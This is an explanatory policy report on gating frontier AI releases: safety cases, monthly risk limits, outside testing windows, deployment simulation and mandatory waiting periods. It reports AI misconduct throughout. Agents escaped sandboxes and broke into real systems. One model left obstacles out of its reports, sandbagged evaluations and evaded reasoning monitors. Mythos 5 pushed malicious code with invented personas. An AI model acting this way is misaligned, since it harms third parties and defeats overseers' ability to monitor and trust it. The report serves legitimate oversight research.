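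OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that week. On 20 September, an agent had gone onto the internet without permission and run for about two and a half hours. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the company had since paused training of its most advanced models and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. It is hard to know whether the gate would have delayed the release without this pressure.

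OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Seven weeks later, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. As thezvi points out, equal scores may then mean that safety is getting worse, because the tests have become less reliable.

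The omissions resemble one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much more honest than the shelved model, but without a pass mark and the shelved model's scores, outsiders can't tell whether it met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it. Outsiders could tell if OpenAI published the pass mark before testing.

### Safety cases

A **safety case** is a structured argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Unlike a list of passed tests, it can show why those tests, taken together, make a model safe to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to industries where a failure could kill people or destroy property. It applies the method to two hazards of advanced AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment,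 in which a model behaves well to conceal other aims.

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. Apollo Research, an outside group that is assessing OpenAI's models, is examining four claims that could form part of one, as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In plain terms, they are:

1. Training did not reward models for working against the company.
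2. Demanding tests do not lead them to do so.
3. They have not tried it during internal use.
4. If they did, their reasoning would give them away.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because seeing no attempts proves much less if models can hide their reasoning. OpenAI's own tests have cast doubt on the fourth claim. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. A checklist could still have "no attempts seen" ticked after this result, but in a safety case the doubt extends to every claim that relies on the monitors.

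A safety case that relies on several layers of protection must give a reason to believe that they won't fail together, since testing each one separately can't establish that. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 1 task in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 10. If the two are independent, sabotage gets through in 1 task in 10,000. But if the model hides its reasoning whenever it attempts sabotage, the monitor might miss 9 attempts in 10, and sabotage would get through in roughly 1 task in 1,100.

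Someone then has to judge the argument. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. On 16 November the company also signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

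Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi thought the four groups were good choices but that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can tell the public that a safety case is weak, which gives OpenAI a reason to write a better one, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

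### A maximum risk per month

AI Futures Project proposes judging a company's whole safety case by one number, the estimated chance that its work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or AI permanently taking control from people. Several outside groups, each with an employee's level of access, would estimate this chance. The regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare it with a maximum, for which AI Futures Project gives the example of 1% a month.

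The figure comes from a scenario in which AI first automates all programming and then, 18 months later at full speed, surpasses top human experts at almost every mental task. In the example, the assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go as fast as they can. They think regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, 18 months gives 54 company-months of risk. If *r* is the risk in each:

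(1 − *r*)^54 = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so *r* ≈ 0.94%, or roughly 1% a month

The same calculation for the 75% case gives about 2.5% a month, so the limit would require each company to cut its risk by more than half. The calculation assumes the 18 months of the full-speed scenario. If regulation extended this to three years, staying within 40% would require a monthly risk of about 0.5%. AI Futures Project adds that the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the monthly maximum would have to be higher than the average.

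One per cent is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. AI Futures Project accepts this, and thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve. A company would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected, and assessors would have to believe that the company would follow them.

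Nobody could confirm such a figure by counting failures. By the rule of three, it would take 300 company-months without a failure to support "below 1% a month", which is 25 years for a single company, and the first failure could be too severe to recover from. The limit therefore depends on the assessors' judgement, and small changes in their estimates can decide the outcome. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.4%. The average is 1.2%, so the company must reduce its risk. If it persuades the most worried assessor to lower their estimate to 1.7%, the average falls just below 1% and the company can continue. METR has already reviewed several companies' risks, but its report contained no numerical estimates of the kind this system would need.

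A risk limit can direct companies to the right response. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, slowing all research by a third would help only a little, whereas withdrawing the model would lower the risk directly and so help the company meet the limit. But a monthly limit gives companies less reason to fund safety research that may take years to produce results.

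### Dangers that are not on the list

The main objection to completion-based gates is that a list can cover only the dangers its author foresaw. After its long-running model escaped the sandbox, OpenAI conceded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." The company proposes to begin with limited, monitored use and turn each new failure into a test. That works for an unwanted GitHub post, which staff can take down, but not for a failure so serious that no one could write a test afterward.

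Whoever writes a list of requirements can also shorten it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's framework that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Holding back one model does prevent less harm when a similar one is already on sale, but this provision lets the least careful company weaken other companies' gates.

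A list set by law would be harder to shorten but slower to extend. Amodei himself warns that AI may change completely in the several years Congress can take to act. A legal list could also be too narrow from the start. OpenAI's own standard covered both GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority and its misleading reports about its work. Exceeding its authority might count as loss of control, one of Amodei's four areas, but it is less clear that the misleading reports would.

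A list of required evaluations is the only kind of gate that makes release depend on what testers find. Under a 30-day minimum wait, OpenAI could have found all of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in the first week and still been allowed to release it on day 30. The wait might have helped testers find more faults, but the rule would not have required OpenAI to act on them. Even an incomplete list blocks models that have the faults it covers, and OpenAI could add the sandbox escape to its evaluations once it knew about it.

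## How much testers can find out before release

OpenAI was able to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its testers noticed the faults before the launch date. Some faults take longer to appear, and others may stay hidden because a model behaves better when it detects a test. A gate can block a release only for faults that testers find in the time they have, and outside testers have rarely had more than three weeks.

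### How long outside testers get

A company can test its own model throughout training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes evaluations of several checkpoints as well as the final version. Outside testers usually get access near the end. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that companies and testers have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the initial research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The UK entry for Opus 4.6 agrees with the system card, and METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The other durations rest on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and testers' reports.

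| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
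| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. The listed testing periods did not grow as models became more capable, but many evaluations have no published length, so the list may not be typical. miclchen warns that a tester who receives a model seven days before launch doesn't necessarily have seven days to test it.

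Testers also need access to the right material. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions about risk. A model's reasoning can show how it got its score. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. However, METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment, so even the longest testing period in the table did not establish how the model would tend to behave. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published about both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

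Two documents from 2025 recommend longer periods. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, which leaves room for a shorter test of a minor update.

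GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose testers had close to the recommended 20 business days, or four weeks. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it delivered preliminary results on 1 August, after about 16 business days. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time.

A minimum waiting period before a model is used does not guarantee testers a minimum amount of time with it. A company could keep Heron out of use for 30 days and give outside testers access for only the last three.

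### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. In Anthropic's system card, Apollo asks readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

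More time would have helped only if Apollo had used it to build those experiments. A gate that required a finished assessment would have made the experiments necessary, although Anthropic might then have looked for a less demanding tester.

AISI did reach a result in its three working days, because it asked the narrower question of whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research when given the role of an assistant inside an AI company. It found no sabotage. The model refused to help with 26% of the safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. AISI acknowledged that it had not tested for any other kind of harm, and that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

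Anthropic's own staff were also under time pressure, and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this had created a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But it warned that when schedules are tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and a misaligned model could use this to influence its own evaluation.

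### The chance of seeing a rare fault

Suppose Heron has a fault that appears on average once in 30 days of testing, and is equally likely to appear at any moment. With *r* as the rate per day (here 1/30) and *T* as the number of days, the chance that testers see it at least once is:

1 − e^(−*rT*)

To see why, divide the period into *n* short slices. The chance of the fault appearing in any one slice is *rT*/*n*, so the chance that it appears in none of them is (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rT*).

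Testers have a 21% chance of seeing the fault in 7 days. They have a 61% chance in 28 days, the period the EU's code recommends, and a 95% chance in 90 days. The last figure again follows from the rule of three, under which testers must wait about three times the average gap between a fault's appearances to be 95% sure of seeing it.

A model may also have many such faults. If Heron had ten, each independent of the others, testers would find about six of them in 28 days. Even in 90 days, they would have only a 60% chance of finding all ten.

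Testers can speed this up by running many copies of Heron at once. With *k* copies, the chance becomes 1 − e^(−*krT*), so ten copies running for three days are as likely to reveal the fault as one copy running for 30. This works for any fault that depends on the total amount of use, such as a bad answer to an unusual request.

Running many copies in parallel can't replace a long test when a fault needs one long unbroken run. An agent that works alone for weeks may gradually lose track of an instruction from the first day, or fill its memory with mistaken notes and act on them. If the fault can't appear until a run has lasted 20 days, the first 20 days of testing can't reveal it, however many copies there are. After that, the chance of seeing it by day *T* is 1 − e^(−*kr*(*T* − 20)), where *k* is the number of copies and *r* is the daily rate at which the fault appears in each copy.

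| Length of testing | One copy | Ten copies | Ten copies, if the fault needs a 20-day run first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 63% | 0% |
| 7 days | 21% | 90% | 0% |
| 28 days | 61% | More than 99% | 93% |
| 90 days | 95% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

The right-hand column contains the best technical argument for a long period of testing, but that argument applies only to models that will work for weeks without a break. If Heron's customers use it for ten-minute conversations, testers with enough computers have little reason to wait for faults that are slow to appear. Testers can also save time by restarting many copies from a late point in a long run, but someone has to complete that run first.

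Very rare faults are hard to find before release, even with more copies of the system or more weeks of testing. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 days of use by a single copy. Ten copies running for 28 days have about a 3% chance of revealing it. If a company then deploys 10,000 copies, it should expect the fault to appear about once a day.

### When a model recognises a test

The formula assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. **Evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0%), but recognised tests more often when asked directly. It identified a single interaction as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. When shown a test and a real conversation side by side, it picked out the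 test 80% of the time, up from 72%.

Opus 4.6 had become better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often, so anyone who counted only its remarks about testing would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The count also depends heavily on the test, since Apollo often found such remarks in its own tests of the same model.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says that it may be underestimating the problem, and lists this among the limitations of its case that the risk from misalignment is low. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also warned that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe. A model could then do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or to improve its chances of deployment.

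One way to rely less on tests is gradual deployment, which Joey KL proposes as an extra layer of assurance because developers learn more from a model in real use than from tests it can recognise. Another approach, which OpenAI has tried, is to make the tests out of real use.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method:

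1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
4. Fix these counts as a forecast. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deception about the use of tools. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method tests a model on prompts that have caused trouble before. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both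 methods cover, the older method was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, and the simulation was right 92% of the time.

The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds. Many rates had barely changed, which favoured that assumption. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer for 8. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one, which is also when the information matters most for a deployment gate.

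Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a gate had allowed up to 10 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed on the forecast even though its real rate was over the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

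The simulation did much better on evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from conventional tests as tests, often for obvious reasons such as exam-style questions. It also classified about 5% of real conversations as tests. Some of these came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or doing homework. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

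Agents are harder to simulate because they read and change files, run programs and send requests over a network. Testing an agent on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's employees. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to distinguish the simulated work from the real work. It mistook the simulation for real work 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

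Outside testers could make rougher forecasts from public data. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. An outside tester would therefore do much better with recent records from the company, and a gate that relies on outside evaluation could require the company to provide them.

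Even the full version will miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the detection formula, a simulation of 1 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of containing it. The ChatGPT version also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so testers can't use it to find a fault that develops over many days of work.

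### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that each agent had to attack a simulated network, for instance to find protected data. Following normal practice, AISI left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

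Agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, 9 of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left behind, which testers could not have seen if they had run only a single copy.

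The design of the exercise was partly responsible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by breaking its limits, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. But agents also went too far in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

By then, Mythos 5 was already in use outside Anthropic. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the company had restored access for a group of approved American organisations by 30 June, after the US government lifted export controls. AISI made its discovery four weeks later.

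Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it really believed this, it might still behave well when deployed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in simulated copies of the exercise. The model's reasons for thinking its targets were fake were often invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Researchers also edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express).

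Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model whose reasoning leads it to treat a real target as fake might do the same when working for a paying customer.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Anthropic replayed the incident many times from one point in the original record. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about which explanation was correct. A failed test is therefore more reliable evidence for a release decision than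 a passed one.

### Finding out late

The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor for the exercise itself, though it has since been building one.

Three days is quick compared with other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and announced them on 30 July. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across records that the search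 had missed. These contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the model had shown a serious fault in testing before its release. The company did not discover this for about seven months. A longer testing period would not have helped unless someone had also read the results, and reading them all is a large job. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

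If testers notice a fault only *D* days after it happens, a test of *T* days can reveal only faults from the first *T* − *D* days, and the chance of finding a fault in time falls to 1 − e^(−*r*(*T* − *D*)). With a delay of 60 days, a 90-day test has a 63% chance of revealing the once-in-30-days fault, instead of 95%, and a 28-day test has no chance. Cutting the delay to AISI's three days would raise the 90-day figure to 94%. For a developer that reviews results slowly, better monitoring may help more than another month of testing.

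### What outside reviewers could conclude

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's overall case for safety. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

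Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is a poor basis for approving the next model, because the main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable.

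For a second review, METR had much better access, including extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it found that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If a deployment gate had depended on this threshold, the outside opinion would have come far too late to keep the gate closed.

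Reviews can be done independently of a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window, so it could cover models that the public couldn't use.

Outsiders can also get more time after something has gone wrong than before a release. AISI had three working days before the release of Opus 4.6. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary.

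## Minimum waiting periods

A minimum wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it starts work. METR's second review of Anthropic came out 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. Amodei (2026) argued more generally in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should hold back the growth of AI's abilities until risk prevention can keep up. The waits people have since proposed range from ten days to nine months and block different things.

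### Filing a fingerprint

annawang's proposal, published on 11 November 2026, gives the most detailed account of how a wait would work from day to day. A legislature sets a waiting period of X calendar days, which starts at 10 and might rise to 90. When a company saves a checkpoint it may want to use, it computes a hash of the weights and files it with an auditor. For the next X days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

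A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a different one. The auditor can therefore check later that the model in use is the one the company filed, without holding a copy of the weights that someone could steal.

Suppose the company training Heron files three checkpoints in March 2027:

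| Checkpoint | Hash filed | First day of wider internal use, if X is 10 | First day, if X is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 11 March | 30 May |
| B | 6 March | 16 March | 4 June |
| C | 15 March | 25 March | 13 June |

On 9 March, safety testers find that A sometimes ignores an order to stop. B probably has the same fault, because it comes from the same training run. Engineers train a repaired version, C. If X is 10, the company may still deploy A on 11 March and B on 16 March, because the rule sets only a date.

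Suppose the company deploys B, and on 18 March an agent running on B starts copying itself to other servers. C is good at finding the copies, but its waiting period has a week left. annawang includes an emergency exception that lets the auditor authorise one named checkpoint to respond to one specific incident. A public body then confirms or revokes the decision within a set time. The company could use C to search for the copies, but not yet for its ordinary work.

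The three waits overlap, so filing more checkpoints doesn't delay the earlier ones. If the company files one every five days and X is 10, the newest checkpoint its staff can use is always between 10 and 15 days old. For a company that files regularly, the rule works more like a constant delay than a series of stops.

The waiting period applies to a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a minimum level of ability are exempt. A company that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty, but annawang doesn't specify what it is.

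The law compares each new model with the last one that completed a wait. Suppose "substantially" means 5 points on some index of ability, and the last model to complete a wait scored 150. A successor at 153 is exempt. The next one, at 156, has to wait because it is 6 points above 150, even though it is only 3 points above its predecessor. If the law compared each model with the one before it, a company could keep improving by 3 points at a time and never wait.

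Training continues during the waiting period because further training of a checkpoint's own weights doesn't count as internal use. Engineers could therefore keep turning A into B and B into C while all three were waiting. annawang considered blocking the next checkpoint's training as well, but argued against it. If every filed checkpoint stopped the training run, developers would file fewer of them, and testers would see less of the model's development. A halt would also create an overhang, because researchers would keep finding better methods while they couldn't train, and the next model would then improve in one large jump.

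### Limits on research

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposes a narrower wait as one of its five principles for legislation. To slow recursive self-improvement, Congress would require 60 to 90 days between the training of a new frontier model and its use in research on more capable ones. The rule would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and only to significantly more capable models, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reported that a qualified agency could extend the period, and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

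Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The model is available immediately for safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei argues even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

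These rules allow a new model to do much that annawang's would forbid. The 14-day rule would let it write code for the company's products or handle the company's accounts on the first day after training. An agent doing that work could still escape from its sandbox or misuse a password. annawang's wait guards against harm inside the company as well as slowing research, while Amodei's mainly addresses the speed of the loop.

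AI Futures Project would keep new models out of AI research for much longer, about nine months. A model might be able to sabotage research, or train its successor to share its aims, well before anyone noticed that it could. The rule would delay such a model's chance to do either. Companies would also probably release each model to the public before they could use it for research, so outsiders would have months of experience with the systems building the next generation.

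Brinton found that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on an index of ability. A waiting period that covered only public release would widen this gap. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless companies also delay development and internal use.

| Proposal | Length | The clock starts when | Blocked during the wait | Still allowed |
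|---|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | The company files the checkpoint's hash | All internal use except testing | Safety testing and further training |
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | Training ends | Research on more capable models | Safety and security work, and other internal uses |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Training ends | Research on more capable models | Other uses |
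| AI Futures Project | About nine months | Training ends | AI research | Other uses, and ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |

### Why a wait slows fast loops most

Let *L* be the number of days a company needs to produce a new generation of models once it can use the previous one, and let *W* be the wait. If each generation needs the last, one full cycle takes *L* + *W* days, and the number of generations in a year is:

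365 / (*L* + *W*)

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

The share of generations lost to a wait of *W* days is *W* / (*L* + *W*), which grows as the build time *L* shrinks. With a 90-day wait, the slower company loses 60% of its generations and the faster one loses 90%. However fast a company builds, it can't complete more than 365/*W* generations a year, which is about four with a 90-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait.

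Under the formula, someone who expects AI to speed up research only a little should expect the rule to have little effect, so a wait might win support from people who disagree about the danger. AI Futures Project makes this point about its nine-month rule, which would have its largest effect if AI research began to accelerate rapidly, when the risk is also greatest. The project also modelled rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. Compared with those rules, the nine-month rule allowed faster progress while models were less capable and slower progress once they were more capable.

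While a new model waits, though, the company continues its research with the previous one, which may be nearly as good. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

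A simplified example shows how much the older model matters. Suppose each generation of Heron takes the same amount of research as the last but doubles the company's research speed. With no wait, the first new generation takes 60 days, the second 30 and the third 15, and the fifth arrives on day 116. Taken literally, infinitely many generations would fit into 120 days, the kind of explosion a speed limit is supposed to prevent.

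| Wait | Fifth generation, if research stops during each wait | Fifth generation, if older models carry on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 116 | Day 116 |
| 14 days | Day 172 | Day 141 |
| 60 days | Day 356 | Day 195 |
| 90 days | Day 476 | Day 218 |

With a 60-day wait, the company finishes the first generation on day 60 but can't use it in research until day 120. The original model therefore builds the second generation, which takes 60 days instead of the 30 the first generation would have needed. The first generation then builds the third by day 150 and the fourth by day 180, when the second becomes available and builds the fifth in 15 days. The wait delays the fifth generation by 79 days, compared with the 240 that the simple formula predicts.

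A wait still prevents the explosion. During any 60-day period, a 60-day wait limits the company to models that existed when the period began, so the models it trains in that time can't speed up research until the period ends. By day 120 the company has finished two generations. But longer waits have diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1.

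Amodei had written in September that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form wouldn't gain that much time. Four months is much less, and a 60-day wait would be a weak tool if its only purpose were to delay superintelligence. But it would also give people two months with each new model before that model started work on the next, a benefit that an estimate of superintelligence's arrival date doesn't measure.

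Other tools can slow research more directly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waiting periods with a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, and with a freeze, which would bar models above a fixed level of ability from AI research, whatever their age. They judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two approaches. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period or freeze has more of its effect later. This makes sense, because taking away the newest models slows a company's research only a little while people still do most of the work.

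That may not last long. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's own index shows Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

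### Checking that a company waits

An auditor with a filed hash can easily check the date, but checking that nobody used the model during the waiting period requires records of what it did. Supporters' common claim that waiting periods are easy to verify is therefore true only of the date.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes records, designed mainly for checking caps on computing power, that could also be used to verify waiting periods. Under the proposal, the company logs all its computing work. Each entry for a model running inside the company includes the model's name, the account that used it, the time, and links to any AI research jobs it launched. The company then sorts the work into research that makes models more capable and everything else, and an outside auditor checks the results. To verify a waiting period, the auditor could search the log for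 research jobs that traced back to a model whose waiting period hadn't ended.

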